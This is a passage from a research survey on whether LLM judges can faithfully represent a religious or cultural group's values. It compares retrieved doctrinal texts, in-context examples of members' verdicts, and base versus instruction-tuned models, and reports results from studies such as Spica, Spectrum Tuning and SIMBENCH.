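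| China | 40.2% | 48.1% | 53.9% |
| India | 61.1% | 61.6% | 70.0% |
| Latin America | 42.0% | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| Africa | 39.2% | 55.6% | 59.5% |
| Average | 49.7% | 57.6% | 62.0% |

The last two columns give the fair comparison because both methods used the person's demographic details. Retrieved values added 4.3 points on average, with the largest gain, 8.4 points, in India. In Latin America the method did no better than a coin toss. Using ten summaries instead of three lowered the average to 60.7%, probably because the extra summaries came from people who resembled the person less. Seo and colleagues did not report a run with summaries from the wrong group. They also tested the method on predicting survey answers, not on judging a chatbot's replies. SPICA, another method, is closer to judging because it retrieves cases that people have already judged.

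No published test appears to have given a judge a tradition's texts and scored its verdicts against those of the tradition's members. In the closest tests, the human raters see the same text as the judge. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a study of how models can generate and apply cultural norms, two annotators and an AI judge scored answers to 50 scenarios against a reference norm. The judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 and 0.71 against 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The human raters in *CRISP* (2026), which trains a reward model on cultural propriety, also received the relevant norm with each answer.

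These checks show that a judge can read a norm much as a person does. They don't show whether the tradition's members would apply that norm to the case, because the raters were not free to ignore it. A direct test would collect members' verdicts without showing them any text, then compare how well judges match those verdicts when given the tradition's own texts, another tradition's texts, or no texts, especially on distinctive cases.

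*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting people's own expectations is feasible. The researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans on whether answers to everyday ethical questions should include something religious, and found that 27 models mentioned religion less often than people expected. But their AI judge only checked whether an answer mentioned religion, so a passing remark about prayer received the full score.

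### Whether the texts can stand in for the members

The main objection to retrieval is that a judge can follow a tradition's texts closely and still disagree with its members. This objection depends on three premises: that the texts state doctrine, that members often judge differently, and that the texts conflict with one another.

The first premise is largely true of the collections in use, which consist of scripture, commentary and legal rulings. It is less true of question-and-answer sites, where scholars respond to ordinary people's circumstances, though even there they are advising the person and not reporting what other believers think. Kadous and colleagues accept that faith communities have refined their moral teaching through centuries of shared practice, and that a model formed without such a community has a gap that instructions only partly fill.

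Catholic teaching on contraception is a well-documented case that bears on the second premise. Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Church's ban in 1968, and it still stands. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, only 8% of American Catholics said using contraception was morally wrong. Among those who attended Mass weekly, the figure was 13%, so including people who seldom go to church doesn't fully explain the gap between the teaching and Catholics' views. A judge that retrieved the papal text would probably prefer an answer that condemns contraception, but most American Catholics probably would not.

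In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value questionnaires and judgments of concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first in a given situation, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Yao and colleagues conclude that a model should aim to match people's judgments of particular situations. If people's own stated values predict these judgments poorly, texts written by others are unlikely to do much better unless members of a tradition regularly defer to them.

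Disagreement between texts is easiest to see in Sunni Islamic law, which has four main schools. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) built a test from 120 questions, each with a separate answer for each school. One question is whether a funeral prayer may be held when the body is elsewhere. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools approve of it, because hadiths record the Prophet praying this way for Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools regard it as a privilege of the Prophet alone. All four schools know the same reports, so retrieving them would not settle the question.

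Rulings on mortgages also disagree in this way. In 1990 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists based in Jeddah, ruled that housing loans with interest are forbidden. The 1999 fatwa bases its exception on the principle that necessity can make forbidden things lawful. It also relies on an opinion associated with the Hanafi school, that Muslims in non-Muslim lands may take part in some otherwise forbidden transactions with non-Muslims. A judge that finds only the 1990 ruling will choose answer A, and one that finds only the 1999 fatwa may choose B, so someone who controls the corpus can control the verdict without changing the judge.

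Naming the school in the prompt solves only part of the problem. The schools may partly explain the split between Pakistani and Somali participants in PRIO's interviews, since the Hanafi school is the most common in Pakistan and the Shafi'i school in Somalia, though differences in income or local custom could also explain it. But models handle the schools unevenly. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) tested leading AI systems on 50 questions and found that they did substantially worse on legal reasoning and on questions where the schools differ. Even Ansari, which is instructed to treat the schools fairly, leans towards the Shafi'i school on one test.

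The premises show that we can't assume retrieved texts will produce faithful verdicts, but the texts may still be useful. A Muslim who has taken out a mortgage from necessity, for example, might still prefer a chatbot that explains the prohibition to one that dismisses it. Only the missing test could show how often members' verdicts follow the texts, and the result may well differ between prayer, where many people defer to scholars, and contraception, where most American Catholics do not.

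### When doctrine is the right standard

Defenders of retrieval can also reply that members' views are the wrong target for some uses. If a Catholic asks whether the Church permits contraception, the correct answer is no, whatever most Catholics think. The same holds for a Hanafi student revising for an exam on the funeral prayer, or a mosque that wants its chatbot to give the rulings its imam teaches. Chao's scoring rules reflect this in a scenario about Catholic belief, where a model loses marks if it presents a defined dogma, such as the sacramental character of ordination, as private opinion.

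This reply is convincing when the question is about what a tradition teaches. It is weaker when the judge has to decide which answer observant Sunni Muslims would prefer, since that depends on what people think. The same pair of answers can have different correct verdicts for these two tasks, so the prompt has to specify which one the judge is performing. A developer could also use both kinds of evidence, first using retrieved texts to reject answers that misquote a source, then using members' judgments to choose among the rest. In the mortgage case, the developer could use the texts to confirm that the 1999 fatwa exists and that answer B leaves out its conditions, but would need members' judgments to learn that 70 of 100 prefer answer A.

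## Showing the judge real members' judgments

A developer who has collected members' judgments can also include some of them in the judge's prompt, listing earlier cases with the verdict a member gave on each before presenting the new case. The argument for this is that decisions reveal people's values more fully than a group label, a questionnaire or a doctrinal text, because a decision shows which value a person puts first when two conflict.

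Suppose the judge sees that members rejected an interest-bearing loan for a new car, accepted one for a daughter's degree when the family had no other way to pay, and rejected a second mortgage for a holiday flat. It can infer from these judgments roughly how great a need must be before this group sets aside the ban on interest, even if no member could state the rule. Neither a list of values nor a search that returned two conflicting rulings would have settled that.

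### What a model learns from examples

This technique, which researchers call in-context learning, doesn't change the model's weights. A language model predicts how a text continues, so after a series of cases that each end in a verdict, it gives the highest probability to a verdict that fits the series. A developer can replace the examples at any time, and members can read them and object.

Such a series can teach the model the form of the answer, how often each verdict occurs, and how a verdict relates to its case. Only the last of these shows much about how a group applies its values. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, separated some of these effects using a questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had filled in. Each model saw one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions and predicted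 the same politician's answer to a further question about values. Haller and colleagues then reworded the values question 50 times and measured how much the model's bias varied, where bias is the gap between predicted and actual agreement across all the politicians.

With no examples, the bias of Llama 3.1 405B had a standard deviation of 30.1 points. Sixty questions with random answers reduced this to 19.9, and the politicians' real answers reduced it to 11.5. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 23.3, 16.5 and 16.2, so random answers reduced the variation almost as much as real ones. Evaluators should therefore compare the effect of a group's examples with the effect of another group's.

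### Judgments compared with a group's name

Past judgments may also add little to what the judge can guess from the group's name. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, had nine open models predict whether users of a debate website would agree with a statement. They gave the models no information about the user, a demographic description, the user's earlier positions (16 on average), or both the description and the positions. Macro F1, an accuracy score that weights agreement and disagreement equally, averaged 50.5% with no information, 56.0% with demographics, 56.5% with earlier positions and 57.8% with both.

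The averages don't show how much the results varied by topic. Earlier positions helped most on topics such as sport and entertainment. On politics and religion, most of the benefit came from demographics, and earlier positions added comparatively little. This is evidence against showing members' judgments to a judge that represents a religious group.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The demographic description included the user's own statement of their political ideology and religion, so it was closer to a short profile than to a census category. The earlier positions could be about anything, including which team of film superheroes would win a fight. Malone and colleagues also removed positions that closely resembled the statement being tested, whereas a developer building a judge for observant Muslims would look for the closest cases. The models were also small (3 to 14 billion parameters),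 and in the Swiss test small models used examples much less well than large ones. The practical lesson is to name the group as well as show its judgments.

### Imitating one annotator at a time

The most detailed test of showing a judge examples comes from He and colleagues. Of their 32 annotators, 21 worked on harmlessness and 21 on helpfulness, with ten doing both. Each person judged 100 pairs of chatbot answers per task, for a total of 4,200 judgments. For each person and task, 40 judgments formed the pool of examples, and the judge predicted the other 60. It first predicted whether the person would have any preference and, if so, which answer they would prefer.

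The prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples, drawn at random from the pool. Some versions added click logs, reasons or both. Annotators gave their reasons aloud while watching a replay of their own session. With four judge models from 2024 and 2025, this made 64 set-ups. On average, they did slightly better than a judge without examples, but the results differed greatly between set-ups. Each row below averages over the other factors that varied.

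| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and click logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts, click logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| One example | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| Two examples | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Four examples | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| Eight examples | 50.3% | 51.9% |

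A single example was slightly worse than none, and the gains levelled off after four. Reasons helped most, but annotators took just under a minute to give a verdict and about five more to explain it. The click logs took no extra work to collect, but they lowered accuracy.

The best set-up across both tasks was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons. Its score rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. The best of 64 set-ups usually scores well partly by luck. After correcting for the number of comparisons, He and colleagues found that only three of the 64 gains on harmlessness were statistically significant, and none of those on helpfulness were.

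The advantage of using the right person's examples instead of someone else's is better established, and it shows that the judge learns something about the individual. On harmlessness, the advantage was absent with one example and reached 4.1 points with eight, while on helpfulness it stayed between 4 and 5 points regardless of the number of examples.

The judge doesn't learn much, though. A far simpler method ignores the case and always predicts the person's most frequent answer. On average, the judge scored 1.9 points lower than this method on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The best set-up would have been eight or nine points ahead, but the same caution about luck applies.

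Neutral verdicts cause much of the difficulty. Annotators had no preference in 44% of harmlessness cases and 31% of helpfulness cases, but without examples the judges predicted this at most 4% of the time. With examples, the judges gave neutral verdicts more often, but still less often than the annotators did. The design may have contributed. For the first step, He and colleagues chose equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples where they could, so the judge could not see how often the person was neutral, which is the only information the simpler method needs.

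One result is more encouraging for judgments that differ from the consensus. When both the annotator and the judge departed from it, the judge chose the annotator's answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two remaining options. But these annotators were professionals from one company's data team, and their differences may reflect personal rating habits more than values. Members of a religious community might have more in common, which would make their examples more useful to a judge applying the group's values.

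People's reasons also help a model predict their answers to opinion surveys. Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025), in *PrimeX*, asked 858 Americans for their opinions on 30 questions and for written explanations of nine of them. GPT-4o predicted the other 21 answers with 42.4% accuracy from demographics alone. Adding the nine opinions raised accuracy to 45.2%, and adding the explanations raised it by about as much again, to 48.1%.

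The gain almost disappeared when the model had to predict opinions on a different topic, with its score rising only from 39.8% to 40.2%. Explanations of views on food and medicine, for instance, were little help in predicting views on economic inequality. A Muslim member's reasons for accepting a student loan would probably help the judge with the mortgage question, but a developer shouldn't expect them to help with a question about raising children.

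### Choosing the examples

Most systems show the judge the cases that most resemble the new one, which can help a little. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023), choosing a person's most relevant past opinions raised the share of exactly correct predictions by up to three percentage points. But a similar case can be a poor guide to a group's values if the group's members were indifferent to it.

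In *Spica*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) added information about the group to the search for examples. They argue that two groups can hold the same values but rank them differently, so the best examples are those that reveal a group's priorities. They first built a bank of scenarios, each with a user's question and five kinds of answer, such as different strategies for handling a controversial request. Group members rated every answer from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate).

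Two measures come from these ratings. Stability is high when members agree. It is the negative of the variance of their ratings of the same answer, averaged over the answers. Contrast is high when members care which answer the chatbot gives. It is the variance of one person's ratings across the answers, averaged over the members. Suppose four members rate two answers to each of three questions, where one answer advises against a loan and the other permits it.

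| Question | Ratings of "advise against" | Ratings of "permit" | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | −0.25 | 2.5 |
| Mortgage | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | −4 | 4 |
| Choice of bank | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The members agree perfectly about the choice of bank, but only because none of them cares. The car loan is the most useful example of a shared norm, since it combines agreement with a clear preference. Spica combines the two measures with the distance in meaning, d, between the example and the new case:

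predicted mismatch = w₁ × d + w₂ × stability + w₃ × contrast + c

Chen and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each group so that the formula predicts how much an example's ratings will differ from the group's ratings of the new case. The system then shows the judge the examples with the smallest predicted difference.

They collected ratings from 544 Americans in four groups, divided by party and by whether they took part in religious activities. Separate participants then rated new answers that GPT-4o had written with the retrieved examples in its prompt. The table shows the change in rating, on the five-point scale, compared with answers written without examples.

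| Group | Most similar examples | Spica |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Examples chosen by similarity alone made the answers worse for both Republican groups, even though the examples came from Republicans' own ratings. Spica produced small gains for all four groups, but with some disadvantage to non-religious Democrats. Its advantage over similarity was 0.16 points for each Republican group and was just statistically significant for the non-religious one. Across all four groups combined, the advantage was not significant. With the small model Llama 3 8B, examples made almost no difference.

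The choice of examples may not be the only cause of the gains. The best version of Spica showed the model both a well-rated and a badly rated answer to each question, while the comparison system showed only the best-rated answer. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on writing answers, so we don't know whether it would improve a judge's verdicts.

Rewarding stability also has a drawback for faithfulness. It favors questions on which members agree, and a judge shown only those will probably be overconfident when members are divided. In the mortgage example, the search might miss the cases that show why 30 of 100 members would accept the loan. A developer could counter this by including some divided cases and showing how many members took each side.

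### Balance and order

The mix of verdicts in the examples can sway a judge regardless of what the cases are about. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They kept the answers fixed and varied only how many of the judge's four examples accepted the answer. The table shows the share of 200 answers accepted in each of two collections of questions.

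| Examples shown to the judge | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two accepted, two rejected (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two accepted, two rejected (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Showing the judge too many accepted answers made it far too lenient, but showing it too many rejected ones didn't make it stricter. On NExT-QA, the lenient judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only seven. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so the accepted examples strengthened this tendency while the rejected ones only offset it.

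The evidence comes from only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the lenient set also contained a different mix of question types. But tests with a single example showed an effect in the same direction. The judge was checking facts, and no one knows whether the effect is as large for value judgments. If it is, it could badly mislead a developer, because a community that approves of most chatbot answers will supply mostly approving examples.

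Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging over several draws of examples, because measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example the prompt contained. Balancing is harmless when the judge chooses between two answers, because the developer can swap the answers' positions so that members' preferred answer is A in half of the examples and B in the rest, without changing what members preferred. Balancing can do harm when the verdict is "approve" or "reject", because equal numbers misrepresent how often the group approves. Stating the true approval rate in words might fix this, but none of these studies tried it.

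The order of the examples also matters. When Haller and colleagues shuffled or removed examples, they found that the last one influenced the prediction especially strongly. If the last of 20 verdicts comes from a member who accepted a mortgage, the judge may give that person's view too much weight.

An older method avoids the ordering problem. In 2023 Siyan Zhao, John Dang and Aditya Grover proposed Group Preference Optimization, which adds a small separate network to a language model. The network trains on the preferences of many groups, learning to predict the rest of a group's preferences from a few of them. It can then do this for a new group without further training. The network receives no information about the order of the examples, so the order cannot affect its predictions. However, the method first needs preference data from many other groups, while a prompt needs only the examples.

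### Whether dozens of examples help

Current models accept prompts long enough for hundreds of judgments, so a developer can include more than eight. The best results with many examples come from the Swiss questionnaire. After seeing 60 of a politician's answers, Llama 3.1 405B predicted the next one correctly 88.8% of the time. The 70B model scored 83.9% and the 8B model 64.1%. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 61.6%. Instruction-tuned versions usually did better than base models on this task, although other researchers report that instruction tuning weakens a model's use of examples.

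Politicians are a favorable case because many of them presumably follow a party line that 60 answers make obvious. Haller and colleagues also didn't compare accuracy with different numbers of examples, so their result doesn't show how many of the 60 answers the model needed.

Two studies from 2026 did vary the number of examples. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) deleted half the answers to each of 140 questions in American opinion surveys and had language models fill them in. The models saw either no examples or the answers that the 10 or 100 most similar respondents gave to the same question. The researchers then checked whether the completed data still showed the true relationship between that opinion and people's political ideology. The table gives the typical error in that relationship when they deleted answers at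 random.

| Model | No examples | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.035 |

The first ten examples brought most of the improvement, and for the stronger model the next 90 added almost nothing. A standard statistical method had an error of 0.038, about the same as the models at their best, and took seconds while gpt-oss-120b took about 15 minutes. The models' estimates were least reliable on surveys about race and surveys about gender and leadership, where a judge of contested values would most need to be accurate.

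In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) gave three models about 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers to surveys of roughly 20 questions on self-driving cars and light electric vehicles. All three models predicted better with about 11 known answers than with about four. Increasing the number to 17 or 18 made a statistically significant difference for only one model on one survey.

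They also tested a method that picks the answer closest in meaning to something the person has already said, without reasoning about the person. With four known answers, the language models did no better than this method on the survey about light electric vehicles. A judge for a community should also be compared with a program that copies members' verdict on the most similar earlier case.

None of the studies discussed here put dozens of a community's own verdicts into a judge's prompt. He et al. used at most eight, a test on Reddit communities used three, and the larger numbers all come from work on predicting survey answers.

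The plateau in these results may not apply to distinctive cases, because a small random sample can easily contain none of them. If a group departs from the general view in one case out of ten, four random examples include at least one such case only 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Eight do so 57% of the time, and 40 do so more than 98% of the time. Including these cases would hardly change average accuracy, since the other nine cases in ten don't depend on them. A developer could use fewer examples by picking distinctive cases on purpose, but would first have to find them by asking both members and the general public about the same answers.

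## Using base models as judges

Better descriptions, texts and examples change only what the judge reads. Some researchers think the problem is the judge itself. A base model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, which requires some grasp of how they think. Further training to turn it into an assistant may make it worse at answering as anyone else. If so, a developer could get more faithful verdicts from the base model than from the assistant.

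### Why assistant training might cause the fault

A base model's original training penalizes it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the words a person actually wrote. The penalty is large when the model gives almost no probability to a minority's answer and a writer gives that answer. If 70 of 100 writers advise against a mortgage and 30 permit it, the model minimizes its average penalty by predicting 70% and 30%.

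Training with a reward model widens the gap instead. Suppose the reward model scores the advice against the mortgage one point higher. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, with β set to 3, that advice rises from 70% to 98%, and the view of the other 30 writers falls from 30% to 2%.

Reward models are probably not the only cause of the narrowing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how closely models' answers matched target proportions, measuring error as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities). In all three model families, the instruction-tuned version had a larger error than the base model, by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. Mistral's developers describe its instruction tuning as imitation of example answers, with no reward model. A version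 of Qwen trained instead on trillions more words of ordinary text did no worse than the original. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also traces the narrowing to imitation, because the example answers cover a limited range of meanings.

A prompt may not fully override a narrow default. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that training a model towards one side of an issue also made it harder to steer towards other perspectives. The direction in which instruction tuning shifts a model depends on the developer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences, and found that instruction tuning made Llama more willing to put the preference first but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

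### How a base model gives a verdict

A base model may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions, so the developer gives it a document in which the next word should be the verdict. In the mortgage example, the document could describe an observant Sunni Muslim, give the user's question and answers A and B, and end with "Answer: (". The model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. The developer divides the probabilities of "A" and "B" by their sum. If A has 0.60, B has 0.30 and everything else has 0.10, the verdict is 67% for A and 33% for B.

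Occhipinti and colleagues used this method with five letters, one for each point on a rating scale. Together, the letters received at least 96.7% of the probability in every base model, so the models were treating the text as a question to answer. Instruction-tuned judges received the same words in their usual chat format, with the start of the reply already written.

### What happens when the prompt names a group

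Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. These were 11 pairs, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version, and one model that came only in an instruction-tuned version. The models judged how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate Twitter posts were. The 7,210 texts already had 43,402 ratings from 971 human annotators.

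Each judge rated the texts with and without a group named in the prompt. The effect of naming the group is the change in s, the similarity score from the first section:

Δs = s(group named) − s(no group named)

One of the comments, the example from the first section, was rated by four men and four women. Prompting Llama 70B to answer as a man raised its similarity to the men from about 0.76 to 0.91, but prompting it to answer as a woman raised its similarity to the women only from about 0.64 to 0.67. When answering as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only two of the four women had chosen.

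Over the whole test, naming a group improved 10 of the 11 base models, and on average it moved them closer to every group. Of the 12 instruction-tuned judges, it helped five, left two unchanged and made five worse. Their average change was close to zero, but they moved closer to White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, and further from Asian people, women, Black people and people with graduate degrees.

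Naming the group in the prompt, compared with naming no group, reduced instruction-tuned judges' agreement most for Black annotators, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. The loss on offensiveness was 0.035 for both Asian people and women, and 0.087 for Black women. Naming the group helped larger models no more than small ones. When Occhipinti and colleagues rewrote the profile as an interview, instruction-tuned judges moved away from all 16 groups on average, while base models hardly changed.

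This is good evidence that assistant training changes how a judge responds to a group's name, but weaker evidence for using base models. Naming the group improved the base models' scores by only 0.014 on average, and they started 0.077 behind the instruction-tuned judges. A typical base model told the group's name was therefore still less faithful than an instruction-tuned judge that wasn't. On the test that ignores how widely a judge spreads its probability, the base models gained more, 0.032.

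### How much of the gain comes from knowing the group

Much of the improvement on offensiveness came from correcting a general error, as with the politeness ratings described earlier. When the prompt named no group, base models rated comments as more offensive than people did. Naming almost any group lowered the models' ratings, which brought them closer to those of people in general. Instruction-tuned judges more often raised their ratings and moved away from the human ones. The more a judge's average rating fell, the more its similarity to human ratings tended to rise (the two changes had a correlation of −0.93).

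Comparing two groups removes any shift in the judges' ratings that both groups' profiles cause. The table shows how much higher Black annotators' average ratings were than White annotators', on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same difference in the judges' ratings when they were told to answer as each group.

| Task | Real difference | Base models | Instruction-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
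| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |

Base models came close to the real difference between Black and White annotators' offensiveness ratings, while instruction-tuned judges exaggerated it by half. On intimacy, the instruction-tuned judges were closer. Both kinds of judge got the direction of the politeness difference wrong, predicting that Black annotators would find the emails less polite than White annotators would. So base models aren't reliably better at predicting how these two groups differ, although they avoided the exaggeration on the most contentious task. Instruction-tuned judges also raised their offensiveness ratings by 0.039 when predicting for women, whose real ratings were almost the same as the average.

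### Learning from examples

Base models might also make better use of members' judgments than assistants do. He et al. used only assistants as judges, so their modest results don't show what a base model could do with the same examples.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *SPECTRUM TUNING*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They assembled more than 90 tasks, including predicting a person's survey answers, ratings of texts and preferences between chatbot replies. The prompt described the task and gave some earlier answers, often from the same person, and the model had to predict the next one. The researchers tried three prompt formats with each instruction-tuned model and kept the best result.

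Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Instruction-tuned models can therefore still use examples to work out what a task requires, but they are worse at using examples to override what they already expect, which a judge has to do on a distinctive case.

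The drop in accuracy was often small. On World Values Survey answers, it was 1.7 percentage points for Gemma, 0.5 for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. The models' confidence changed much more. Gemma's average penalty rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave to a person's real answer fell from about 22% to 2%. A developer who only needs the better of two answers may lose little by using an instruction-tuned judge, but could lose much more if they use the judge's probabilities to train another model.

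Two of the seven improvements came on the task closest to judging, predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on this task from 38.0% to 44.6% for Gemma and from 36.0% to 39.5% for Llama, but lowered it from 52.0% to 46.3% for Qwen. Instruction-tuned versions also usually did better than base models in Haller and colleagues' tests on Swiss politicians. Politicians who follow a party line may be easier to predict because their answers vary less, although nobody has tested that explanation.

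### Training that keeps the base model's range

Sorensen and colleagues propose a different kind of further training, which they call Spectrum Tuning. It starts from a base model and works as follows:

1. Choose a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and shuffle the examples.
2. Write out a description of the task, followed by each question and its answer. Leave out the description one time in five.
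3. Have the model predict this text, but penalise only its errors on the answers. If the description is missing, ignore the first answer too.
4. Adjust the model's weights, then move on to another task. Go through the whole collection only once.

The model has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything such a person might say. It can use earlier answers to predict later ones better. Training on the data only once makes the model less likely to memorise particular answers and become overconfident.

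The researchers tested the new models on tasks from sources they had not used in training. With examples in the prompt, the new models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in three and fell short in two. They improved more over the base models when the prompt had only a description. In that case, base models put about half their probability on valid answers, while the new models put more than 90% on them. The new models also predicted the spread of people's answers at least as well as base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. They therefore followed descriptions almost as reliably as an assistant, without narrowing their range of answers as much.

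Sorensen and colleagues also gave this training to the instruction-tuned models. The models' average error in predicting the spread of answers fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for models that started from the base version. Assistant training had apparently suppressed the range of answers without removing it. This weakens the case for using base models in particular, because a developer with access to an assistant's weights may be able to restore that range.

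Another option is to change the assistant training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* proposes setting a target mix of perspectives for questions that need one. The model then learns to give the highest-scoring answers it can while staying close to that mix.

### Predicting individual people

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested the same view on a much larger collection of human behavior. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The tasks include gambling, economic games, moral dilemmas and deciding whether a string of letters is a real word. A model reads each transcript and predicts the person's responses.

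Models with further training predicted people less well than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. The gaps were small but appeared in every type of experiment. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain them, because the models' most likely choice also matched the person's less often.

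The gap has grown in newer versions of Qwen. It averaged 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. If other developers' models follow the same trend, studies of older models understate the problem.

The gap was largest on reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts and biases people reason with, and that assistant training then replaces these with correct answers. Few of the experiments concern religious or political values, so the results are only indirect evidence about a judge for the mortgage question.

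Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller collection of experiments, beat its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data. The purpose of further training therefore seems to matter more than whether a model has had any.

### Why personal details did not help

Binz and colleagues also told the models about each participant, including their age, gender, nationality and education where these were available. The effect of these details ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and base models benefited no more than instruction-tuned ones. This seems to conflict with Occhipinti and colleagues' finding that naming a group helped almost every base model. The wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the difference, since Binz and colleagues presented the details as an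 interview and Occhipinti and colleagues' base models improved with an interview format too.

A more likely reason is that the transcripts in Psych-201 include the participant's earlier responses. Once a model has a record of someone's 50 bets, their age adds little information. Occhipinti and colleagues' judges were given no earlier ratings, so the group's name was their only information about the group. Earlier responses would also correct a general error, such as rating everything too harshly, and this correction accounted for much of the benefit of naming the group in the rating tasks.

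The two studies also predicted different things. Two groups can have different average ratings while members of the same group disagree widely, so knowing someone's group may not help much in predicting that person's next answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the details didn't help even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior.

No experiment has distinguished between these explanations. If the first is right, naming the group matters most when the developer has no members' judgments to show the judge, though Malone and colleagues got their best results when they both named the group and showed the judge its members' judgments.

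### Consensus and contested questions

A judge may need different abilities when members agree and when they are divided. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, had 45 models predict what share of a group would choose each answer to a question. The questions came from 20 datasets covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other subjects. The score compares the model's error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same probability:

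S = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of a uniform guess)

The error is the total variation distance. In the mortgage example, 70% of members prefer A, so a guess of 50% is off by 0.20. A judge that predicts 60% is off by 0.10 and scores 50. One that predicts 95% is off by 0.25 and scores −25, even though it has picked the majority's answer. (The published scores use the average error of a uniform guess across each dataset.)

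Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score when normalized entropy passed about 0.8. Normalized entropy measures disagreement, from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when people divide equally among all the answers.

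For a question with two answers, the 0.8 threshold corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The mortgage question has an entropy of 0.88, just inside the range where base models do better, while a question that divided members 80 to 20 would fall in the range where instruction-tuned models do better. The threshold is an average over many kinds of question, so either judge could be better for this one.

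Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed the task better, and subtracted 1.74 points by making their predictions too narrow. Whether it helped or hurt overall depended largely on model size.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
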